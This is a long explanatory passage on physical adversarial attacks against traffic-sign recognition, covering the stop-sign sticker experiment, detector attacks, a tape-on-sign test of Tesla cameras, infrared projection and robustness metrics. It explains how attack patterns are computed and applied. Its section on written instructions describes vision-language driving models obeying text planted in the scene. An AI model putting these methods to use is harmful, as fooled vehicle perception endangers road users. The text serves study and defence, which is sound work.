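1. They ran it with a mask covering the whole sign and measured the size of the perturbation by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.
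2. They looked at where the changes were concentrated, which turned out to be a few fairly small regions.
3. They drew rectangular masks over those regions.
4. They ran it again inside the rectangles, this time with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The choice of norm determines whether the algorithm is penalised for concentrating the change. Suppose it can either change one pixel by 1 or four pixels by 0.25 each. Under L1, both options carry a penalty of 1, so if one pixel influences the classifier more than the others, it is best to change only that one. Under L2, the penalty is still 1 for the single large change but only 0.5 for the four small ones together, which favours spreading the change out. L1 is therefore good for finding sensitive spots.

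The perturbation inside the rectangles came out solid black and solid white. The researchers said this was because such a small area needs large changes. They called the design "camouflage abstract art", and it is the one in the well-known photographs.

To make the stickers, Evtimov and colleagues printed a full-size stop sign, cut out the rectangles and used the rest of the print as a stencil to place them on a real sign. This required only a colour printer and a camera, but also some adjustment by hand. White rectangles on ordinary paper did not appear fully white in photographs, so they switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. In pictures taken from far away or at a sharp angle, resizing mixed the white with the surrounding colours, so they made all the stickers larger than RP2 had specified. They credit these adjustments for the success rates they report, so an attacker's first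 attempt would probably do worse.

### The two classifiers

The researchers knew of no publicly available classifier for US road signs, so they trained their own. They called it LISA-CNN, after the LISA collection of US sign photographs and the convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition. The collection covers 47 kinds of sign, many of them rare, so they kept only the 17 most common. They used at most 500 pictures of each, which left 4,597 pictures, including 500 of stop signs and 141 of the Speed Limit 45 sign. LISA-CNN was a small network with three convolutional layers and one final layer, and classified 91 per cent of its test pictures correctly.

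The researchers resized all pictures to 32 by 32 pixels before classification. The stop signs were 30 inches (76 centimetres) wide, so if a sign filled the picture, each pixel covered nearly an inch of it. At this resolution, a narrow sticker may be only a pixel or two wide, which helps explain why larger stickers worked better.

The researchers built the other classifier, GTSRB-CNN, from a published design and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of German road sign images. They had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the data with US ones from LISA. GTSRB-CNN correctly classified 95.7 per cent of its test pictures and all but one (99.4 per cent) of the researchers' own 181 photographs of stop signs.

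Neither model was part of a car, and both had modest accuracy for a safety-critical task. LISA-CNN misclassified nearly one in eleven ordinary test pictures. This does not explain the attack's success, because both tests compared the altered sign with a clean one, which LISA-CNN recognised in every lab photograph and every sampled video frame.

### The lab test and the drive-by test

In the lab test, the researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 fixed positions. Five were 5 feet away, at angles of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Three were at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and one each at 25, 30 and 40 feet (about 12 metres). The researchers also photographed a clean sign from the same positions. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier identified the clean sign correctly and gave the attacker's chosen answer for the altered one.

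For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car and began recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign. They drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour and stopped recording after passing it. They then took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on the result. Taking every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

The researchers tested three kinds of change to the stop sign. For the first, a subtle poster, they covered the real sign with a full-size print of a stop sign that had faint changes all over it. For the other two, graffiti and abstract art, they put stickers on the real sign. They also tried a subtle poster on a Right Turn sign, changing only the arrow.

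| Attack | Classifier | Target | Lab test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle poster, stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% (15 of 15) | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers, stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% (10 of 15) | no result reported |
| Abstract-art stickers, stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% (15 of 15) | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers, stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% (12 of 15) | 87.5% |
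| Subtle poster, Right Turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% (11 of 15) | no result reported |

A car that took a simple majority vote over the sampled frames would get the wrong answer, because the abstract-art stickers succeeded in 84.8 per cent of them. The stickers failed mostly in the frames least useful to the driver. Evtimov and colleagues found that both classifiers went back to "stop" when the camera was within about 5 feet of the sign, a distance a car covers in less than a fifth of a second at 20 miles per hour.

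The percentages look more precise than they are. Each lab figure comes from only 15 photographs, so one more failure would lower it by almost seven points. An attack that worked from 82 per cent of all possible views would succeed in all 15 photographs about one time in twenty if the positions were chosen at random, and they were not. The drive-by percentages come from many frames but only two recordings per test, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

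The group also attacked Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier that they had not trained themselves. With one sticker on a microwave oven, the model classified it as a phone from nine of ten camera positions. With a sticker on a coffee mug, it classified the mug as a cash machine from ten of 14 positions and as some other wrong object from the remaining four. These results are evidence that RP2's success did not depend on the road-sign classifiers being small and home-made.

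### Narrow wins and sudden failures

The success rates count only which class came first. This table gives the top two classes for some of the lab photographs, with the classifier's confidence in each on a scale from 0 to 1 (SL is short for Speed Limit):

| Camera position | Graffiti, LISA-CNN | Abstract art, LISA-CNN | Abstract art, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft, 0° | Stop 0.40, SL 45 0.27 | SL 45 0.64, Lane Ends 0.11 | SL 80 0.88, SL 70 0.07 |
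| 5 ft, 15° | Stop 0.40, Yield 0.26 | SL 45 0.39, Stop 0.30 | SL 80 0.94, Stop 0.03 |
| 5 ft, 45° | Yield 0.21, Stop 0.20 | SL 45 0.37, Stop 0.31 | Keep Right 0.82, SL 80 0.12 |
| 10 ft, 30° | Stop 0.34, SL 45 0.26 | SL 45 0.47, Stop 0.30 | SL 80 0.77, SL 100 0.11 |
| 15 ft, 0° | SL 45 0.54, Stop 0.22 | SL 45 0.79, Stop 0.05 | SL 80 0.98, SL 100 0.01 |
| 15 ft, 15° | SL 45 0.67, Stop 0.15 | SL 45 0.79, Stop 0.06 | Stop 0.90, SL 80 0.06 |
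| 40 ft, 0° | SL 45 0.54, Stop 0.21 | SL 45 0.68, Stop 0.14 | SL 80 0.99, SL 100 0.002 |

The abstract-art stickers fooled LISA-CNN in all 15 lab photographs, but some results were close. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, "Speed Limit 45" beat "Stop" by only 0.37 to 0.31, and at 15 degrees by 0.39 to 0.30. The classifier's confidence in its top label was below 0.5 in four photographs and averaged 0.62 across all 15, compared with about 0.97 for the right answer on a clean sign. A little more glare or dirt might have changed the close results back to "Stop" or made the attack stronger.

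The attack succeeded by its narrowest margin on the Right Turn sign at 5 feet and 30 degrees, where the classifier ranked "Stop" first and "Yield" second, both with a confidence that rounds to 0.13. This counts as a success for the attacker, but the classifier had little confidence in any answer. A developer could set it to decline to answer when its top confidence is that low, but this rule wouldn't stop the subtle poster attack on the stop sign, where the average confidence in the wrong answer was 0.81.

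The graffiti stickers failed five times, four of them at 5 feet. In one of those four, the classifier labelled the sign "Yield", which was still unsafe. The stickers worked every time at 15 feet or more.

GTSRB-CNN was usually highly confident in its answer, whether or not the stickers fooled it. From 15 feet, it was 98 per cent confident in "Speed Limit 80" when the camera faced the sign directly, but 90 per cent confident in "Stop" when the camera moved 15 degrees to the side. At 20 feet and the same 15-degree angle, it was 97 per cent confident in "Speed Limit 80" again. Because the output changed so abruptly, the results at the 15 tested positions are a poor guide to what happens between them.

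### What the tests left out

RP2 is a white-box attack, which means it needs the model's parameters. The researchers had these because they had built or downloaded the models. They defend using a white-box attack by arguing that an attacker might reverse-engineer a car's software and make a close copy, and that people who design defences should prepare for the strongest attacker. Both arguments are reasonable, but the researchers made separate stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN and left open whether physical perturbations transfer between models. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that stickers copied from the published photographs could fool a different model.

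Schneier (2017) discussed the research in the blog post *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, and one reader objected that an attacker needs to know something about the target and that swapping road signs by hand would be an easier way to cause mayhem. That is a fair point about most vandals, but an attacker might still prefer stickers because other drivers would see a swapped sign and could report it.

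The cropping also favoured the attack. A person cropped each photograph to match the pictures RP2 had worked from. When the researchers used a partly random crop that still contained most of the sign, the abstract-art stickers' targeted success fell to an average of 70 per cent against LISA-CNN and 60 per cent against GTSRB-CNN. Untargeted success was 90 and 100 per cent respectively. The untargeted figures matter more for safety, because a car that misclassifies a stop sign as "Keep Right" also fails to stop. Some of those errors could come from the poor crop rather than the stickers, so it would help to know how often the classifiers recognised a clean sign under the same crop.

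In a car, an object detector has to find the sign before a classifier can label it. The researchers did this step perfectly by carefully cropping the images by hand, so the experiment didn't test one of the stages at which the attack could have failed. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues called attacks on detectors "the next logical step".

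The range of conditions was narrow too. The light varied from indoor to outdoor, but the researchers did not control it, and they left partly blocked signs for later work. They took all the angled photographs from the left of the sign. Evtimov and colleagues ran the driving tests in a mostly empty car park, with a team member holding the sign. Eykholt and colleagues say that an attack with high success in both kinds of test is likely to work in common driving conditions. This claim goes beyond their results, which do not cover rain, darkness or ordinary traffic speeds.

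A test with random stickers of the same size in the same places would also have been useful. The comparison with a clean sign shows that the stickers caused the errors, but not how much of the effect came from the computed pattern rather than from covering sensitive parts of the sign. The pattern probably mattered a good deal, since LISA-CNN gave the attackers' chosen answer, out of 17 possible ones, from every position. Random stickers would be more likely to produce a mixture of wrong answers.

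The researchers also did not test whether people would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism. They thought this was a reasonable assumption because many signs have graffiti on them, but said user studies might be needed to confirm it.

### Did the stickers fool a self-driving car?

In the drive-by test, a person drove the car while a phone recorded video. The researchers extracted the frames, cropped them and gave them to a classifier that was not connected to the car's steering or brakes. The experiment did not test any vehicle's own recognition system, and no car drove through a stop sign because of it.

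Many reports described the experiment differently. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* said the researchers "tricked self-driving cars" in every test of the altered stop sign. Digital Trends' *Stickers on street signs can confuse self-driving cars, researchers show* said the team used a few stickers to confuse "a self-driving car". The story was still circulating in July 2026, when 十八子金名 (2026) claimed in *停车路牌贴胶带，AI误认限速标志加速冲过*, a video post on the Chinese site Sina, that a few strips of tape would make a driving AI accelerate past a stop sign.

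A reader could easily, but mistakenly, assume that the researchers had tested an autonomous vehicle's computer. The paper introduces its field test as a simulation of an autonomous vehicle, and a summary from one of the universities involved, Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules*, describes the question as whether an altered sign could make "the computer of an autonomous vehicle" misclassify it.

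Some early accounts were more careful. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, noted that the researchers had trained their own model rather than using a commercial system. Morris also quoted their FAQ, which says the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) noted that the training set had only about 4,500 signs and that the classifiers in real cars were probably more robust. However, the article wrongly described white-box access as the ability to show the classifier signs and see its answers. That is black-box access, which would not be enough to run RP2 as the researchers tested it.

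Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) observed in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that earlier studies had generally measured attacks like the stop-sign stickers only on academic models. In 2025, their team at UC Irvine announced results for the sign-recognition systems in vehicles on the road.

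## From a fooled classifier to a fooled car

The sticker experiment fooled a classifier, which is not enough to support the common claim that anyone with a printer can endanger cars on the road. To do that, the attack also has to work on an object detector, and on the camera and software that a manufacturer sells. It has to work on more than one make of car, because an attacker at the roadside can't choose who drives past. The misread sign then has to change how the car drives. Researchers have tested each of these steps since 2017, with mixed results.

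### Do the stickers fool an object detector?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the pictures and videos from the sticker experiment through two widely used detectors. YOLO predicts boxes and labels for the whole picture in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers considered significance tests unnecessary because the result was so clear.

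Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping in the original experiment. Cropping a photograph tightly to the sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes a sign 40 feet away look much like one 10 feet away, which removes most of the variation in distance and angle before the classifier receives the picture. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and does so inexactly, so the stickers land in a different part of the box each time. It also uses more pixels and some of the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no evidence" of a physical pattern that could fool a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

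That was a fair summary in October 2017, but the experiment could not show what a determined attacker might do. The stickers had been made for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and they could have failed against YOLO because it was a detector or simply because it was a different model. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), an earlier paper by the same group, had tested some printed signs computed against YOLO itself, and those had failed too. But nobody had yet adapted RP2 or a similar method to a detector.

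By December, three of the four critics had fooled a detector themselves, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), though they needed very conspicuous patterns. The group behind the stickers also replied, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They adapted RP2 to a version of YOLO that divides the picture into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each. Any one of those 1,805 boxes can detect the sign, so the new objective lowers the highest stop-sign probability in any box. Early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture. The researchers therefore had the algorithm place and rotate the sign at random in every round.

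The aim was to make the sign disappear, not to change its class. This table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed it:

| Detector | Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

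The stickers worked in most frames against the detector they were made for, but outdoors they worked in fewer than one in five frames against the other detector, Faster R-CNN. Even that figure may overstate their effect, because Faster R-CNN had to be 80 per cent confident before a detection counted, and the results include no count for an unaltered sign. Filming also began only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign.

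To supply the missing comparison, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, printed three stop signs with a pattern over the red area, left the white letters unchanged, and stood each beside a real stop sign in a car park. They then drove towards each pair at 5 to 15 miles per hour with a phone filming from the windscreen. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It recognised one of the altered signs as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, and never recognised the other two. It mostly detected nothing where the altered signs stood, although it labelled one "person" in 190 frames and another "sports ball" in 160.

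Chen and colleagues had full access to the detector they attacked, and their signs transferred poorly to seven others, which they tested on 15 indoor photographs of each sign. Six of the seven found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign made for an untargeted attack. The "person" sign transferred better, with three of the seven finding a stop sign in four photographs or fewer.

The critics were right about the original stickers but wrong to suspect that detectors couldn't be fooled. An attacker who has a detector's parameters can make it miss a stop sign. Without them, the attacker must rely on transfer from another model, which in these tests ranged from good to nearly useless depending on the pair of models. Carmakers do not publish their models, so how well attacks transfer matters a great deal for real cars.

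### A strip of tape and an 85 mph reading

In February 2020, the security company McAfee published a test of Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system in two cars that people could buy, a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. The researchers began with stop signs but switched to speed-limit signs because cars at the time did not brake for stop signs on their own. Fooling one of those cars with the stop-sign stickers would therefore not have changed how it drove.

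The researchers built their own classifier, fed it images from a webcam, and devised four stickers that made it misread a 35 mph sign. When they showed the same sign to the Teslas, the attack worked almost immediately, and the display in the Model X showed 85. They then removed stickers to see when the effect would stop. One piece of black electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 centimetres) long, was still enough to cause the misreading by lengthening the middle bar of the 3.

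Some Teslas of that generation could set their cruise control to the speed limit the camera read. When the driver double-tapped the lever to turn this on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that hackers had made several Teslas speed up by 50 mph, but the driver in the test braked well before the car reached 85. According to Fortune (2020), nobody was hurt.

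McAfee had informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019. By its account, both were grateful for the research but had no current plans to fix the existing system, and Mobileye said newer versions of the camera handled such cases. The researchers tried a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera and could not reproduce the misreading, but they called this testing very limited. New Teslas by then no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed signs. Many cars on the road still had the older camera. Tesla did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

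This is good evidence that a misread sign can change what a car does. It is weaker evidence about computed attacks, because the tape's design was not computed. The tape made a 3 look more like an 8, and a hurried person might also misread it, though McAfee says many people who saw the sign noticed nothing wrong. The four stickers are stronger evidence about computed attacks, because they were designed on one model and worked on a commercial product whose inner workings the researchers did not know. However, that result comes from a single, old product.

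### Four car models and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks work across products. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried attacks meant to hide a sign. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and say only that they are four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed limits, and C2 recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign.

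The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, SIB (2019), and FTE (2022), which had reportedly fooled one commercial car. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two surrogates, a newer YOLO and a Faster R-CNN. With five pairs, three attacks and two surrogates, there were 30 combinations.

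The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. The driver started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 miles per hour, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it. Every car showed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
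|---|---|---|
| RP2 (detector version) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. Both successes were against C2's recognition of stop signs, and neither attack could hide a speed-limit sign from the same car. Oddly, RP2, the weakest of the three attacks in its original tests, fooled a car on the market, while FTE, the strongest, fooled none. How well an attack transfers between research models seems to be a poor guide to which products it will fool.

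With only three runs per combination, one that worked half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 may not be complete failures. The figures of 6.67 and 51.6 per cent are also only roughly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted video frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But they got this figure by adding up the sales of all five brands, although they tested only four, and by treating every model of a brand as if it behaved like the one on the list.

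### Hiding a sign and faking one

The low success rate may be partly due to what the cars do after recognising a sign. Wang and colleagues parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, and took it away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 acted every time as if the sign were still there. The software had stored the sign and its position, and cleared the entry only when the car had passed that point. The researchers call this spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for less than three seconds.

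A car that stores signs in this way needs to recognise a sign only once. To hide the sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment of the approach. To fake a sign, it needs to succeed only at one. Suppose the approach consists of m separate moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a sign = pᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

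Over ten moments, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time succeeds at all ten in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of approaches. An attack that fakes a sign 10 per cent of the time succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The hiding attack is therefore less likely to fool the car, even though its success rate at each moment is nine times as high.

The moments are not independent, because a sticker that works in one frame will usually work in the next. If the attack either worked at every moment or failed at every moment, the chances would go back to 90 and 10 per cent. The chances for a real car must fall between these and the formulas' results, so the formulas probably underestimate the chance of hiding and overestimate the chance of faking.

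Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas, in which p varies with distance, to attacks on models they had full access to. RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly all frames taken from beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of those taken between 5 and 10 metres, and its average over all distances was 56.8 per cent. When they accounted for memory, the chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach fell to 6.6 per cent. For SIB it fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent. A version of SIB that fakes stop signs had only about a third of the hiding version's success rate when they counted frames, but it succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time when they accounted for memory.

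The number of moments also depends on speed, so the slow car-park test may have made the attacks harder. A car that can first recognise a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it has about 18 chances to do so at 5 miles per hour, but only three at 30 miles per hour. An attack with 90 per cent success at each moment would hide the sign in 15 per cent of the slow approaches and 73 per cent of the fast ones. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might therefore do better on a road, although motion blur and other changes could work against them. By the same reasoning, the two successes against C2 are impressive, because that car stores signs and still missed the stop sign throughout three slow approaches.

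Memory can't be the whole explanation, because C1 did not store signs and still resisted all six attacks the team tried on it. The researchers could not examine the cars' internal systems to find out why.

They also left out attacks that turn one sign into another, as the original stickers did. The effect of such attacks would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. If it does, the attack only has to make the car misread a speed-limit sign at the end of the approach, when the car is closest. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away.

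### Fake signs on production cars

If faking a sign is easier than hiding one, attackers should have more success with objects that cars mistake for signs. In an early example, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), a projector on a drone displayed a traffic sign and a Mobileye 630 PRO issued a false notification.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to make pictures that look to people like logos or street art but that a detector labels as a particular sign. The researchers printed these as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each arrangement. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97 per cent. They had computed the pictures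 on a public detector, so this was a transfer attack. It succeeded far more often than the hiding attacks on the car-park roof.

This agrees with the prediction but doesn't test it cleanly, because the method for making the pictures was also new. In computer tests on eight detectors, that method succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time, against 17.0 per cent for SIB, so both better pictures and the cars' memory may have contributed. The pictures are also fairly conspicuous. Of 121 people surveyed, 21 per cent thought the picture contained a real sign, and only 41 per cent thought it was something they might see in daily life.

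A car can show a false sign on its dashboard without acting on it. Ma and colleagues tested whether a car would act on fake stop signs in a driving simulator. The car stopped for their fake in all ten runs, but never for the fakes from three earlier attacks. The detector recognised SIB's fake, for example, only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision.

Other work finds the same gap between what a model detects and what a car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes attacks that caused more than 70 per cent misdetection but had no effect on a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), where pedestrians carry the patterns, several attacks frequently caused the model to detect stop signs that weren't there, but the car didn't stop, and the cause is still unclear. Some attacks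 do change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation* cites work by Sato and others in which patches on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

### Infrared light and edge patches

In much of the other recent work, researchers try to make the change to a sign harder for people to notice. Near-infrared light suits this purpose because people cannot see it but many car cameras can detect it. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) project a pattern onto the sign by shining an infrared torch through printed transparent film. The equipment costs less than $50. The attack assumes that the camera has no infrared filter and that the attacker can submit pictures to the classifier and read its scores, for instance through a car's debug interface.

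They report success rates of up to 100 per cent, including in a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, but these are best cases. In digital tests, the hardest task was to turn a stop sign into a chosen speed limit. On a classifier for German signs, this worked at most 76.4 per cent of the time, at 10 lux, which is close to darkness. The digital tests went no higher than 5,000 lux, whereas Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and the car-park tests took place at 25,000 or more. The digital results are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack works in ordinary daylight, when sunlight makes the torch's beam less visible.

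In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) replaced the film with a display that forms an infrared picture with rapidly moving lights. An attacker can change the picture or switch it on from a distance, so the sign could stay normal until a particular car arrives. They tested the attack on two signs and 12 models from up to 20 metres away and found high success rates.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put a thin printed band around the edge of a sign and leave the number or arrow in the middle untouched, since that is where drivers look. The band fooled the classifier it was made for in 78.3 per cent of photographs and three others in 43 to 52 per cent. However, the signs were sheets of A4 paper, photographed with a phone from no more than 1.5 metres away and cropped before classification. The success rate fell with distance even within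 that range. This is the same kind of evidence as the sticker experiment provided eight years earlier, but weaker because the distances were so short.

The original method also still works on newer classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two RP2 bars covering about 19 per cent of a Speed Limit 35 sign fooled four standard classifiers in ten of 16 photographs. Two of the four were transformers, a more recent design than the convolutional network. A new training method reduced this to four of 16, but the bars had been made for other models. An attacker who made them specifically for the improved classifiers might do better.

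### Written instructions

Some researchers now use vision-language models to steer vehicles and robots. Such a model takes in pictures and written instructions and replies in text, which can include driving commands. It can also read words in the picture, so an attacker could write an instruction where the camera will see it instead of computing a pattern. *CHAI* (2025) calls this command hijacking.

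*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test in which a model received six camera views from a car and chose from a fixed set of commands. It mistook an advertisement for an instruction and chose to turn right. In another case, it followed the user's instruction to drive forward despite a "Road Closed" sign. Training the model to ignore writing in the scene would address the first error, but the model will then miss more road signs. If developers instead train it to obey writing, it will follow more advertisements.

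The paper's defence checks the words against the rest of the picture. In one test, a drone has to make an emergency landing on a roof without hitting anyone, and an attacker has put the words "Safe to land" on a roof full of people. The defended system detects the people, treats the sign as misleading and picks another roof. This works because the rest of the picture contradicts the words. The defence would help less against a false "Road Closed" sign, since an open road and a closed one can look the same from a distance.

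Written attacks may also transfer between models more easily than stickers, because a computed pattern exploits details of a particular model, while "turn right" means the same thing to any model that reads English. This is a conjecture until somebody tests the same words on several commercial systems, as Wang and colleagues did with altered signs.

### Would anyone do this?

Researchers carried out the attacks in all of these tests, so the results show what is possible but not how often anyone tries it. McAfee said in 2020 that an adversary could feasibly cause harm this way, but described the work as "highly academic at this time".

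*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is easier than making the stickers. Signs also blow over in the wind, and no detector finds every standing sign. Designers therefore have to make self-driving cars safe at junctions where the stop sign is missing or undetected.

This is a strong argument about hiding attacks. It is weaker for fake signs, because a car that copes well with a missing stop sign may still brake hard for one that appears on a billboard beside a motorway. Such attacks would also be hard to detect. Infrared light leaves no mark on a sign, and a driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the dashboard will probably assume the camera made an ordinary mistake.

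## What robustness means and how it is measured

A robust model keeps giving correct answers when somebody changes its inputs. Robustness is relative to a set of inputs and a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker can make. Without both, the claim that a model is robust can't be tested.

In the stop-sign experiment, the attack's success rate against LISA-CNN varied with the design of the stickers and the cropping of the photographs. Each rate holds only for particular photographs and a particular threat model, so no single rate measures LISA-CNN's robustness in general.

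Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a testable claim: 90 per cent accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 (about 8/255) and the attacker has full white-box access. The claim also needs the name of the test set, since 90 per cent accuracy is far easier to reach on handwritten digits than on photographs.

### Accuracy, fog and the whole car

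A classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary pictures without being robust, as the undefended CIFAR-10 networks described earlier were. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, therefore lists each model's accuracy with and without an attack.

Resistance to natural corruption, such as blur or fog, is separate from adversarial robustness because no attacker chooses the corruption to cause an error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) measures it as average accuracy over many types and strengths of corruption. In an adversarial test, by contrast, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to each picture.

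A model can do well under attack and badly on corrupted images. Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The standard network got 74.4 per cent right, while three networks trained to resist attacks got 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent. Across all types of corruption, training against attacks usually helps: one such network averages 82.82 per cent, compared with 73.46 for the standard one. But someone who needs a classifier for foggy roads could choose badly by looking only at results under attack.

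Reliability is a property of the whole system. Wang and colleagues calculated that a car that stores the signs it has detected can often cope with a detector that misses them in many frames. Conversely, a classifier that no sticker can fool doesn't help if the object detector never finds the sign.

### Robust accuracy and attack success

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. The model classifies 900 correctly before the attack and 550 correctly after it. Its robust accuracy is 550 out of 1,000, or 55 per cent. The attack success rate covers only the 900 images that the model got right before the attack. The attack made it misclassify 350 of them, so the rate is 39 per cent. The two figures do not add up to 100 per cent because the 100 images that the model got wrong before the attack lower its robust accuracy but are left out of the attack success rate.

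The attack success rate can make a poor model look good:

| Model | Right before | Right after | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 900 | 550 | 55% | 39% |
| A less accurate model | 600 | 500 | 50% | 17% |
| A model that always answers "stop" | 100 | 100 | 10% | 0% |

The last row assumes that 100 of the images show stop signs. No attack can change the answer of the model in that row, but the model is useless. Robust accuracy is therefore the better measure for choosing a model, ideally alongside clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. The attack success rate is better for comparing attacks on the same model.

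Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. There are too many perturbations to check them all. At a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, which allows up to about 10^3,780 versions of the picture. Testers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. If the attack misses a perturbation that would have worked, they wrongly count that image as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack inflates it.

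### Gradient masking

The usual attacks follow the gradient, so a model can appear robust because its gradient is useless to them, a problem called gradient masking. For example, a classifier might give a picture a score of 5 for "stop" and 3 for "yield", which the usual formula turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer to any picture, but it brings the probability of "stop" for this picture so close to 1 (the gap is about 10^−87) that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss then becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. The model is as easy to fool as before, but a tester who relies on PGD will report that it is almost perfectly robust.

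Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found gradient masking in a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30 per cent. An improved version of PGD with the usual loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67 per cent, whereas a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22 per cent. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that rounding errors produced zero gradients in classifiers of paper ballots.

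Some defences mask the gradient by design. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

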